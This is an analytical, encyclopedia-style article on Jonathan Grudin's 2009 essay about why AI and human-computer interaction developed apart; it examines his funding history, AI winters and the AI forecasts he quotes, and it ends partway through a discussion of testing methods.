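# Jonathan Grudin's "AI and HCI: Two Fields Divided by a Common Focus" (2009)

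## The essay, its explanation of the divide and its periods

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, playing chess or understanding speech. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers, including what a screen should show, how to name a command and why newcomers give up on a program. AI got its name from the call for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. HCI researchers organised later. SIGCHI, the group behind the field's largest conference, formed in 1982 within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals. The conference, CHI (for computer-human interaction), first met under that name in 1983.

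Artificial intelligence (AI) and human-computer interaction (HCI) both deal with computers and intelligent behaviour, yet for decades they had little contact. In *AI and HCI* (2009), a ten-page essay in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *AI Magazine*, Jonathan Grudin argues that the two fields had different goals, sponsors and machines. They also came to compete for money, people and attention, so HCI did well when AI did badly. He expected cheaper hardware to end the separation.

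### An HCI researcher in AI groups

In *about jonathan*, a short self-portrait, Grudin says that his father was a mathematician and his mother a psychologist, and that he has degrees in both subjects. The two fields also have roots in these subjects, since AI grew out of mathematics and engineering and HCI out of psychology. According to the CV on his website, he took a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of California San Diego in 1981 and then worked as a software engineer at Wang Laboratories, a computer company. From 1986 to 1989 he led a team at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a US industry consortium with a strong programme in AI. He then held posts at Aarhus University and the University of California, Irvine, and was at Microsoft from 1998 until 2022.

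Grudin once believed in AI's largest promises. In *A Moving Target* (2012), a long history of HCI for a handbook, he recalls that as a student in 1970 he read a magazine forecast that machines of superhuman intelligence were several years away. He concluded that people should do what they enjoyed, and moved from physics to mathematics and from politics to literature.

At Wang, MIT, MCC and Microsoft, Grudin was an HCI person in an AI group, and the distance between the fields puzzled him. Researchers in both fields claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders, since the two built early AI programs and also studied how people think. The handbook history makes the logical case for closeness with a question: "What are intelligent machines for if not to interact with people?" Some researchers did work in both fields. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* published both kinds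 of research, and SIGCHI and its AI counterpart in the ACM, SIGART, cosponsored conferences on intelligent user interfaces. But Grudin observes that little of that research reached the main conferences and journals of either field.

The essay grew out of an attempt to close the gap between AI and HCI. In *Usable Artificial Intelligence*, Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues (2008) proposed a workshop on the gap for that year's CHI conference in Florence. Grudin was one of the proposal's five authors. Discussion continued for about a year afterwards by wiki and telephone conference, and led to a special issue of AI Magazine on "Usable AI", *Vol. 30 No. 4* (2010). The issue is dated Winter 2009 but went online on 3 January 2010. Besides Grudin's history, it contains three general articles on usability and AI and seven case studies of particular systems.

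In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on “Usable AI”*, the editors Jameson, Spaulding and Yorke-Smith (2009) describe the divide as one of outlook. An AI researcher with a "monocular" view improves the algorithm and makes assumptions about the user, while an HCI researcher with one improves the interaction and makes assumptions about the algorithm. Their example is a program that schedules people's personal activities. If its algorithm rests on a false assumption about how people plan their time, or how much information they are willing to type in, later work on the interface won't fix the problem. They recommend a "binocular" view, in which one project designs the algorithm and the interaction together. Grudin's essay explains why so few people had worked that way.

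Grudin had been working toward the subject for some years. In 2005 he published "Three Faces of Human-Computer Interaction" in a journal of computing history. It compared three groups that study computer use and seldom read one another's work: human factors and ergonomics (the older discipline that fits equipment to trained operators, often for military or industrial customers), information systems research in business schools, and CHI. It did not cover AI. The article led the ACM's magazine *Interactions* to ask him for a regular history column, where in 2006 he wrote about the separation of AI and HCI in "Turing Maturing".

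In 2006, Nova's blog post *About AI and HCI* quoted a passage from Grudin's column that contains much of the essay's argument but orders the causes differently. In the column, Grudin traced the fields' differing priorities, methods and standards of assessment to their funding, which came from governments for AI and mainly from industry for CHI. In 2009 he traced them to the fields' goals. The essay is also more optimistic. In the column, machine learning's help to interface design depended on "appropriately modest goals", whereas the essay ties it to falling costs.

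### How the fields came apart

Grudin accepts the editors' contrast between people who devise algorithms and people who improve their use, but he does not think it explains enough of the divide. He argues that half a century was long enough for a hybrid field to appear, unless something kept pushing AI and HCI apart.

Grudin begins with the two fields' goals. AI set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while the CHI branch of HCI tried to improve applications as they approached widespread use. AI's goal is distant and uncertain, so it needs a patient sponsor. Governments filled that role and were also the main customers for AI products. CHI drew its participants and ideas from companies that sold to a mass market and wanted results soon.

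When government patience ran out, AI entered what its researchers call a winter, a period in which funding and public belief in the field fall sharply. The reference article *AI winter* describes a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research stops.

Each field's goals also determined which machines it used. Ambitious AI programs needed mainframes and, later, costly workstations. CHI researchers cared about equipment that ordinary buyers could afford, or soon would. Progress in hardware did not bring the two fields together for a long time because, as Grudin explains in the handbook history, AI researchers needed a lot of computing power and saw its price fall, while HCI researchers kept to low-priced machines and saw their power rise. The difference began to matter less only when an ordinary machine could run some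 AI programs.

The two fields also differed in who used their systems and whether those users had a choice. Grudin built his 2005 article on the idea of discretionary use, which means using a computer because one wants to. An airline's reservation clerk has to use the booking system, but a traveller who books a flight online can go elsewhere. CHI researchers concentrated on people like the traveller, and especially on their first encounters with a program. The users of AI systems were more often like the clerk, for instance military staff with a speech system that someone else had bought. Human factors specialists studied such users, so even when AI projects paid attention to users, they seldom brought AI researchers into contact with CHI. AI researchers also judged success by technical performance, while CHI researchers judged it by how people fared with an interface.

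Grudin also claims that AI and HCI competed for the same limited money, students and attention, so one field did well when the other did poorly. This goes beyond explaining their separation, since two fields can ignore each other and both prosper. Forecasts about AI contributed to the competition, because students had little reason to research menus and screen layouts if people would soon be talking to intelligent machines.

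This step is less secure than the ones before it. If governments paid for AI and industry paid for CHI, it is not obvious that the two fields were after the same money. Some government programmes and company laboratories paid for both, which partly answers the objection. Grudin also writes in his handbook history that when funding rose, demand for researchers exceeded supply. This suggests that the fields competed for people at least as much as for grants, which makes sense because they often shared a computer science department.

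The argument ends with what the essay's abstract calls platform convergence, where AI becomes usable on the same inexpensive, widespread systems that HCI researchers study. By 2009 machine learning could run on a standard PC, or on a server that a user reached through a web browser. Grudin writes that CHI researchers seldom take up a technology before it is coming into wide use. Graphical interfaces had existed since the early 1960s, but CHI turned to them only after they succeeded commercially in 1985. By the same logic, AI would enter the CHI mainstream once it was on everyone's machine, and Grudin called more interaction between the fields "all but inevitable". But he added that AI researchers would have to keep exaggerated claims out of their research, and that the two communities still lacked a good place to meet.

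### Seven periods

Most of the essay is a narrative in seven periods, which follow the fortunes of AI.

| Period | AI | HCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | Founding and high hopes; disappointment by 1960 | Scattered early work, no field yet |
| Early 1960s | A brief lull | Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Generous US defence funding turns AI into a major field | Slow growth, mainly in the psychology of programming |
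| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | A long winter in Britain and the United States | Major laboratories form; SIGCHI follows in 1982 |
| 1980s | A boom, set off by Japan's "Fifth Generation" AI project | The CHI conference begins; the Macintosh draws in computer scientists; AI has most of the funding and attention |
| 1990s | Another long winter | Computer science departments add HCI courses and staff |
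| 2000s | Steady gains in machine learning, on ordinary computers | More HCI researchers use AI techniques |

Sketchpad illustrates the proposed mechanism. By 1960 the first AI programs had disappointed, and the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for other uses for two very large government-funded computers. They gave access to Sutherland, a new graduate student, who built Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on the screen. In this case AI's decline freed computer time rather than money.

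Grudin calls the first downturn, the lull of 1960, a passing cold front and credits the Soviet satellite Sputnik with reviving interest in research. But he dates the launch to 1958 instead of October 1957, and both dates fall before the lull it supposedly ended. New funding better explains the recovery. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) at ARPA, the US defence research agency, and support for AI grew quickly from then on.

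Grudin summarizes this history in a timeline titled "The Changing Seasons of AI and HCI", which runs from 1950 to 2000 and contrasts periods of strong AI funding and optimism with winters and downturns. Its AI landmarks are Alan Turing's 1949 remarks in the London *Times* that computers might eventually compete with the human intellect, the Dartmouth workshop, the creation of IPTO, the Lighthill Report (the 1973 British review after which UK funding nearly vanished), the Fifth Generation project and the internet bubble of the late 1990s. The timeline also marks three high points for HCI, each during one of AI's low periods: Sketchpad, the formation of the major laboratories, and the acceptance of HCI in many computer science departments.

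The timeline is weak evidence for the neat match between AI's seasons and HCI's fortunes. Its only numbers are years, so the seasons reflect Grudin's judgement of the funding climate and the public mood. It also marks no low points for HCI, which leaves out half of the claim. And it omits the first CHI conference in 1983 and the commercial success of the Macintosh in 1985, which could well count as high points for HCI but happened during an AI boom.

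### The limits of the history, and two versions of its claim

Grudin acknowledges that the essay is selective. He calls it a social history of the forces that affected work across the two fields, and says that it does not trace how the ideas behind usable AI developed. He sees history as more a matter of choosing a perspective than of being right or wrong. In the handbook chapter he concedes that a history can be wrong in its details, and notes that most people who write about HCI's past took part in it, which gives them "rich insights and questionable objectivity". His view of history is fair as a description of a narrative, but the resource-competition claim is about cause and effect, and it can be wrong whatever perspective one adopts.

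Organising the story by AI's eras also has a drawback, because it places every event in HCI in an AI summer or an AI winter and never shows the reader what periods HCI's own history would suggest.

Grudin mostly uses HCI to mean CHI, which covers SIGCHI, its conference and three journals. He gives less attention to human factors, information systems and information science because CHI and AI are often in the same computer science departments, which makes their lack of contact the most striking. During the 1980s boom, the American and British governments paid for a good deal of human factors research on speech and expert systems, in the hope of getting people to use them. A broad definition of HCI would count this as HCI benefiting from AI's boom, but the narrow one excludes it. Grudin himself departs from the narrow definition when he counts the growth of a technical group in the Human Factors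 Society, and progress in management information systems, among the signs that HCI blossomed during the AI winter of the 1970s.

Grudin makes the claim more strongly in the body of the essay than in the abstract. In the body, he writes that HCI "languished" when AI was ascendant and thrived during AI winters. In the abstract, HCI still flourishes in the winters, but when AI is in favour it is only "moving more slowly". A field that languishes has stalled, or nearly so, so one boom in which HCI plainly grew would count against the stronger version. The milder version allows growth in every period, so testing it requires comparing rates. Grudin's account of the 1960s, when HCI "bumped slowly along", fits the milder wording. The 1980s also fit that wording better, if they fit either, because CHI was founded and expanded in that decade, which is hard to call languishing. It remains unclear whether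 CHI would have grown faster with AI out of favour.

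## Budgets, laboratories and membership: did HCI rise when AI fell?

If AI and HCI competed for resources, HCI should have grown faster when AI was short of money, partly with money, machines or people that AI had lost. Grudin gives many figures for the AI half of this comparison.

| Item | Figure in the essay | Price basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, 1963 | $14 million | 2009 dollars |
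| Project MAC, late 1960s | over $20 million a year | 2009 dollars |
| AI in two European programmes, ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey, from 1984 | over $200 million a year | not stated |
| AI spending by 150 US companies, 1985 | $2 billion | not stated |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, a US defence programme, 1988 | $400 million | 2009 dollars |
| Attendance at the main US AI conference (AAAI), 1986–88 | 4,000 to 5,000 | – |
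| AAAI attendance, 1990 | under 3,000 | – |
| AAAI attendance, 1991 | under 2,000 | – |
| AAAI attendance, 2009 | just under 1,000 | – |

The essay gives no such figures for HCI. It bases its account of HCI's rises and slowdowns on events, such as the opening of a laboratory, and on Grudin's judgement of how the field was doing.

The $2 billion of company spending may be adjusted for inflation. Grudin repeats the figure in a longer chapter, *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, where he gives all prices in 2007 dollars. If the essay's figure is also in 2007 dollars, the companies spent only about $1 billion in 1985 dollars.

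### Sketchpad and the 1960s

Grudin's first example of HCI using resources freed by AI's setbacks is Sketchpad. In his account, Ivan Sutherland got access to Lincoln Laboratory's TX-0 and TX-2 computers because AI had disappointed the managers. Grudin cites no document or witness for that motive in the essay. In the longer chapter, he writes that the engineer Wesley Clark was instrumental in building the two machines, to demonstrate time-sharing (several people using one computer at once) and other new ideas. They cost on the order of $10 million in 2007 prices. A program for drawing on a screen was close to the computers' original purpose. Myers (1996), in *A Brief History of Human Computer Interaction Technology*, names the Air Force and the National Science Foundation (NSF) as Sketchpad's supporters. An AI project may still have given up hours on the TX-2, but Grudin doesn't identify one.

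AI recovered quickly. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, explains that the Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik. That may be why the essay dates the satellite's launch a year too late. In 1963, the year of Sutherland's thesis, ARPA began paying for Project MAC. The essay treats MAC's budget as support for AI, but the project also developed time-sharing, without which few people could have used a computer interactively. Some of the $14 million therefore paid for things that HCI later needed.

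ARPA also paid for interface research directly during AI's best years. Myers lists a pen-based tablet, a 1964 system that recognised hand-drawn gestures, and a 1968 program with icons and menus. ARPA, NASA and an Air Force centre together funded Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which produced the mouse in 1965 and demonstrated on-screen windows and mouse-based editing in 1968. Sutherland, who directed ARPA's computing office from 1964, supported Engelbart. Myers wrote his history to show that government-funded research mattered to HCI, and he names sponsors without giving amounts, so his list can't be used to compare this funding with AI's. But it is a problem for Grudin's periods, because if Sketchpad counts as a high point for HCI, Engelbart's system should too, and it dates from an AI summer.

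Grudin could reply that these were demonstrations on very expensive machines, while the psychological study of ordinary users got little support. That is a fair description of the 1960s, but Sketchpad was also such a demonstration.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Grudin's long winter begins with the British cuts that followed the Lighthill Report of 1973. Two years later DARPA (formerly ARPA) ended a large programme on speech understanding. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that no such winter took place in his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'". SIGART, the ACM's interest group for AI, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, which was one in eleven ACM members. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that growth in the use of the phrase "artificial intelligence"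 in Google's digitised books stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, but that the phrase became steadily more common during the 1970s.

Elite laboratories could lose ARPA funding while the field grew because most of the field had never had it. ARPA awarded its large AI contracts without competitive review, mainly to MIT and Stanford, and those laboratories suffered when it became stricter. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered contracts worth $2 million a year "cut to almost nothing". Meanwhile, computer science was expanding. US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's next column on AI, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). A lecturer at a growing department could take up AI without an ARPA contract. Haigh suggests that the decade came to be seen as bad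 for the whole field because people at the famous laboratories gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs.

Haigh's evidence is limited because membership of an interest group measures interest, not funding. He calls his two sources a first step. They are enough to reject the idea that the field was shrinking, but they don't show how much money AI lost.

According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI programme of the 1980s, George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded practical results, cut speech research drastically and held the computing office's total budget flat. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of that budget at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent by fiscal year 1980.

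However, little of the money AI lost seems to have gone to HCI. DARPA's total funding fell in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976. During the Vietnam War, Congress had pressed the Pentagon to pay only for research with a military use, so AI's losses were partly due to a general decline. Within computing, Heilmeier favoured projects such as a simulated naval command centre. He also promoted Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language AI researchers preferred.

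The British case is narrower than the essay implies. Haigh writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. He thinks it is unclear whether the report had much effect on funders in other countries.

AI and HCI both gained people and attention in the 1970s, so the decade counts against Grudin's claim on those two measures. The claim could still hold for funding if HCI's new laboratories were paid for with money that AI had lost.

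### Who paid for the first HCI laboratories

Grudin names six places where influential HCI laboratories formed during the AI winter. Four were companies: Xerox, at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation and Bell Labs. The other two were the British Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit and the University of California San Diego.

PARC's group is the best documented. Schirvar (2023), in *Machinery for managers*, reports that the AI pioneer Allen Newell, then a consultant to PARC, proposed a group there on the psychology of computer users in January 1971, two years before the Lighthill Report and four before the end of the speech programme. He told the company to expect a "substantial payoff (in dollars)". The group started in 1974 with two of his doctoral students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, and Newell advised it for three or four days a month.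 Xerox hoped to dominate the market for office machines, and the group first studied how people edit manuscripts on a computer.

An AI founder helped to start PARC, one of HCI's most important laboratories, but AI's decline had nothing to do with the proposal. PARC also didn't fill its posts with AI researchers whose grants had ended. Schirvar notes that many of its first staff came from Engelbart's laboratory. ARPA had supported their work on interactive computing for years.

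Some other organisations were also founded too early to belong to the winter. The essay lists the Human Factors Society's technical group on computer systems among those formed during the winter, but in the longer chapter Grudin dates the group to 1972. He also dates a British centre for ergonomics and HCI at Loughborough University to 1970.

The timing of the remaining laboratories fits the AI winter better. Grudin describes the groups at Bell Labs, Digital, San Diego and the Applied Psychology Unit as recently formed in 1980. But he also gives a reason for companies' interest that doesn't involve AI. Computers were getting cheap enough to sell to people without training, and IBM, which was about to launch its personal computer, had begun to treat software as a product. Such a company needed psychologists whether or not DARPA was cutting speech research.

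The Applied Psychology Unit is a better candidate for a transfer, since public money paid for both it and British AI. But the unit belonged to the Medical Research Council, while the Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill's report. Money saved at Edinburgh would have had to move from one council to the other, and Grudin doesn't suggest that it did.

### HCI's growth during the 1980s boom

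The next AI boom began when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981. US companies founded MCC in 1982, and DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983. The programme was supposed to produce a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

AI certainly had a lot of money in these years, but the essay's figure of $400 million for Strategic Computing in 1988 looks too high. It equals about $225 million in 1988 prices, a quarter of the $879.5 million that DARPA's *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget Justification of Estimates* (1988) gives for the whole agency that year. Earlier budgets were much smaller. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, relayed a trade-press report of a rise from $50 million to $95 million for fiscal year 1985. Roland and Shiman put the programme's total at a billion dollars, or about $100 million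 a year over ten years, and say its managers were fighting to protect their funds by 1987. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* reports that the part of the programme that bought computers for researchers shrank substantially in a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988.

Grudin's longer chapter attributes the 1988 figure to a history of Pentagon computing whose title covers only 1962 to 1986. The figure may therefore be a projection, or cover more than Strategic Computing. If the programme was already in trouble in 1988, AI's fall began a little earlier than the essay's figures suggest.

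HCI did well throughout this boom. SIGCHI formed in 1982, a year after the Japanese announcement. According to the longer chapter, more than 1,000 people attended the first CHI conference in 1983, about as many as attended AAAI in 2009. Half of the 58 CHI papers came from seven laboratories, and industry psychologists dominated the programme.

The Macintosh then changed who took part in HCI. Apple launched it in 1984, but it sold poorly until 1985, when a version with four times the memory could run programs for page layout and office work. Its success made graphical interfaces the main subject at CHI. There were too many possible icons, menus and window arrangements for psychologists to test with careful experiments, and exploring them took programming skill. Computer scientists joined in large numbers, including graphics researchers who cared more about interaction than about realistic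 images. The essay places HCI's acceptance by computer science departments in the AI winter of the 1990s, but in the longer chapter Grudin mentions the spread of HCI courses together with this influx of the late 1980s, when AI was still doing well.

Some AI funding also went directly to HCI researchers. MCC hired many of them, including Grudin, for projects written in Lisp. Work on adaptive interfaces and advice-giving programs became more common at CHI in the late 1980s, and it came from laboratories such as MCC and PARC that could afford an expensive workstation for everyone. The jobs ended when the AI boom collapsed and MCC closed its AI-oriented HCI programme, after which fewer AI papers appeared at CHI.

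Grudin has some direct evidence of competition in the 1980s. MCC turned down some HCI projects because they didn't promise a tenfold gain in productivity, a standard better suited to AI's ambitions than to improving a menu. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* moved so far toward AI after 1985 that in 1989 it spun off a separate journal, *Knowledge Acquisition*, which it reabsorbed in 1996, well into the next AI winter. These cases show AI crowding out particular HCI projects and papers, but not that HCI as a whole grew more slowly than it would have otherwise. HCI gained a conference, a mass-market product and a new profession within a few years, so it is a poor example of a field that was held back.

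### The 1990s winter and the National Science Foundation

Haigh accepts that AI collapsed in the late 1980s, and calls what followed a two-decade slump. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. The commercial boom had been based on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Customers found they had to hire new specialists to maintain the rules, and Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff doing this in 1989. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

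The fall in AAAI attendance fits this history, though it exaggerates the loss of researchers. Haigh writes that by 1984 the conference had started to feel like a trade show, so many of those who stopped coming were probably from companies. Attendance also kept falling in the 2000s, which Grudin treats as a good decade for AI. He says CHI attendance had also peaked years earlier, and he blames highly selective conferences that practitioners had stopped attending.

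AI lost less ground in universities. In 1991, a low point for AI, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student. It gave the area a modest nine lecture hours, the same as HCI.

DARPA's money went mostly to faster computers. Haigh, quoting Roland and Shiman, says that the agency redirected its computing research toward high-performance machines for numerical work. Pentagon plans from 1991, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chart Page*, also favoured high-performance computing. Spending on it was to rise from $108 million in fiscal year 1991 to $350 million in 1997, while spending on machine intelligence and robotics was to fall from $162 million to $143 million. These figures are planned spending for the whole Defense Department, so DARPA's own AI programme may have fared worse. But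 they don't suggest that defence money was moving from AI to HCI.

Grudin's stories about the NSF suggest that money moved from HCI to AI. He writes that much of the budget of its Human Interaction Program went to AI topics. A programme manager told him in the early 1990s that he was proudest of doubling the already sizable funding for natural language understanding. After researchers on multiagent systems (AI programs that work together) lost their DARPA support, they persuaded a friendly manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems. The associate director was dismayed to find out.

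The manager's remark is good evidence of his priorities and his freedom to act on them, but weak evidence of how much money he moved. It was a boast, and Grudin published it more than fifteen years later without giving a name or a sum. How to interpret the remark also depends on what the programme was for, since a manager could reasonably regard work on understanding ordinary English as research on human interaction. Grudin doesn't say who told him the multiagent story. The NSF's award records could show how large the shifts were.

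If the stories are true, they support Grudin's claim that the two fields competed for the same grants, but they weaken the essay's idea that HCI thrived on what AI left behind. In this case, the AI winter made the competition worse for HCI. AI researchers who had lost one sponsor sought funding from HCI's, which is a natural result of a funding cut.

The claim that HCI rose when AI fell is more convincing for students and jobs, because a student choosing a thesis topic or a department with one post to fill has to choose between the fields. Grudin writes that support for AI graduate students dropped sharply in the 1990s, and that the number of HCI students swelled as the number in AI fell. But he gives no figures, and some people moved towards HCI while AI was thriving. Jim Hollan and Gerhard Fischer, both from AI, began to take part in CHI during the 1980s AI boom.

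### What three downturns can establish

The essay describes three AI downturns, each with one high point for HCI. This is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on which high points are counted. AI was out of favour for roughly half of the years from 1960 to 2000, so if HCI's high points fell at random, all three would land in downturns about one time in eight. The first CHI conference and the success of the Macintosh both came during an AI boom. If they are included, three of the five high points fall in downturns, and chance alone would produce at least that many half the time.

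Cheaper computers also explain much of the pattern. The HCI laboratories of the late 1970s formed as companies prepared to sell computers to untrained people. HCI's growth in the 1990s followed the success of the Macintosh and then, in 1990, of Microsoft's Windows 3.0, which brought graphical interfaces into businesses and government agencies. HCI would probably have grown in both periods even if AI had been booming.

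The evidence is consistent with the milder version of Grudin's claim, that HCI only moved more slowly when AI was in favour, but gives it little support. Testing it would take yearly figures for HCI, such as grants, doctorates, new posts and CHI attendance, and equivalent figures for AI and for computer science as a whole. Without the figures for computer science, growth across all of computing could be mistaken for one field's gain at the other's expense. The evidence up to 2009 supports the claim that the two fields competed in particular places, such as MCC's project reviews and the NSF's grant programmes, but doesn't show that HCI as a whole rose because AI fell.

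## Forecasts, ideas of intelligence and research methods

AI and HCI might have stayed apart even without competing for grants. Grudin argues that AI researchers expected so much of machines that work on interfaces seemed pointless to them. He adds that the two fields had different ideas of intelligence and tested their systems in different ways. Much of his evidence is quotations, some of which read differently in the original sources.

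### The forecasts and their sources

Grudin quotes three forecasts from AI's first period of great optimism. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Grudin read this forecast as a student.

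If the forecasters were right, intelligent systems would soon solve the world's problems, including any left in interface design. Grudin writes that researchers who believed this had little use for work on screen layouts, command names and text editors. He infers this without quoting an AI researcher who said so, and the inference depends on what the forecasters meant and how many of their colleagues agreed.

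Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found the original sources of many early AI forecasts. Simon's sentence is genuine, but it comes from a passage about jobs. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser thinks it is unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI. That reading may be too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in a task that machines do better, provided the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. The passage counts more strongly against Grudin's inference, because Simon also expected people to spend more of their time maintaining the automated system, and they would have needed usable controls.

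Good's forecast is genuine too, though he kept changing the date. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had named in 1962.

The Minsky quotation is much less reliable. Darrach (1970) reported it in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites a history of AI that mentions a long written rebuttal, and a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". The article has other faults. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described hurrying after the robot down a corridor, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers at the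 time and never demonstrated anything for him.

Grudin mentions none of this. He also writes that other leading researchers expected a "Renaissance machine" by 1985, but that phrase isn't in the article. Darrach wrote that a common reply to Minsky's timetable was "give us 15 years", which would mean 1985. Darrach also reported that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla".

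Despite the denial, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Grudin would have done better to quote that sentence. Still, a false quotation in a popular magazine can influence students as much as a true one, as it did Grudin.

Grudin's statement that AI researchers at the time believed autonomous, intelligent machines would come soon is harder to defend. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later still. Nearly three quarters therefore expected such machines to take at least 20 years, which is plenty of time for an interface project to become useful.

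Grudin's inference works better for the 1980s. Muehlhauser finds that the decade's excitement was mainly about commercially useful expert systems, and that few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. But AI researchers and the press regularly announced that people would soon communicate with computers mainly through speech and ordinary language. This forecast was more modest than Good's, but it was a more direct threat to CHI because it concerned CHI's own subject.

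### Licklider's estimate

Licklider, whose ARPA office paid for much of the early AI research, drew a different conclusion from a similar forecast. His 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

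In the partnership Licklider envisioned, people would set the goals, propose the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He expected the years of this partnership to be intellectually the most creative in history. By his estimate, it would end between 1975 and 2465. Grudin calls this "breathtaking uncertainty" and notes that the people Licklider funded were at the optimistic end of the range.

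Licklider's reasoning is a good argument against the idea that faith in AI made interface research pointless. Even on his shortest estimate, five years of development would be followed by ten years of use. A research manager could therefore accept the Air Force forecast and still fund better interfaces. A student choosing a field for a whole career might decide otherwise, so the forecasts probably influenced career choices more than research budgets.

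### Two ideas of intelligence

Grudin thinks the forecasters went wrong because of their idea of intelligence. Turing, Minsky, Good and John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, all began as mathematicians. Much of mathematics follows from repeatedly applying a few rules to a few axioms. Early AI researchers favoured theorem proving, chess and checkers, which work the same way. If intelligence means applying exact rules accurately to a small set of symbols, computers are ideally suited to it, and a program that solves such problems seems only a small step from a human mind. McCarthy later wrote that, of the original participants, only Newell and Simon had studied human behaviour.

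HCI researchers started from the assumption that people are ambiguous and imprecise. Someone may read "save" as "keep a copy" or as "replace the old version", and a designer cannot determine which from any rule about labels. According to Grudin, a central tenet of HCI is that formal rules are not enough to design any complex interaction. Designers have to test the interaction with people, preferably early and often.

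The part about chess has independent support from a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote there that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have found the core of human intellectual behaviour.

But the founders were less alike than Grudin suggests. He cites Good's idea that a first step toward an ultraintelligent machine would be a program that plays chess with the back-row pieces starting in random positions. In 1962, three years before the essay Grudin quotes, Good had instead written that the main problem was to match the undeveloped mind of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then enlarge the machine to the level of a baby and educate it.

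In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd, who wrote a famous language program at MIT in 1968–70 and later moved to HCI, recalled that McCarthy liked formal logic and Minsky did not. The most admired people at MIT were virtuoso programmers, who built things to see what they would do. Carnegie, where Newell and Simon worked, was more interested in theories of how people think. The MIT habit resembles HCI's insistence on trying things out, although HCI researchers watch the person using the program rather than the program itself.

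This does not rule out a weaker version of Grudin's claim. Winograd said Minsky had a basic faith that human intelligence is similar in nature to the programs AI researchers write. Someone can hold that faith without favoring logic, and it still gives them little reason to study people using computers.

### Two ways to test a speech interface

Grudin compares the methods of CHI with those of human factors, whose specialists tested AI's expensive systems. Both groups studied people, so the contrast in their methods doesn't follow directly from the ideas of intelligence discussed above. Human factors specialists trained people first, then ran controlled experiments and used statistics to find small but reliable effects. Many CHI researchers watched a small group of new users and looked for large problems.

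Suppose a military agency wants to choose between two versions of a speech system for its operators. It trains 20 operators until their performance levels off, and each then gives the same commands to both versions. If one version misrecognizes 5 percent of commands and the other 4 percent, the agency needs about 6,700 commands per version, or roughly 340 per operator, for a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming the errors are independent. The work is worthwhile because the operators will give many thousands of commands a year and can't switch to another product.

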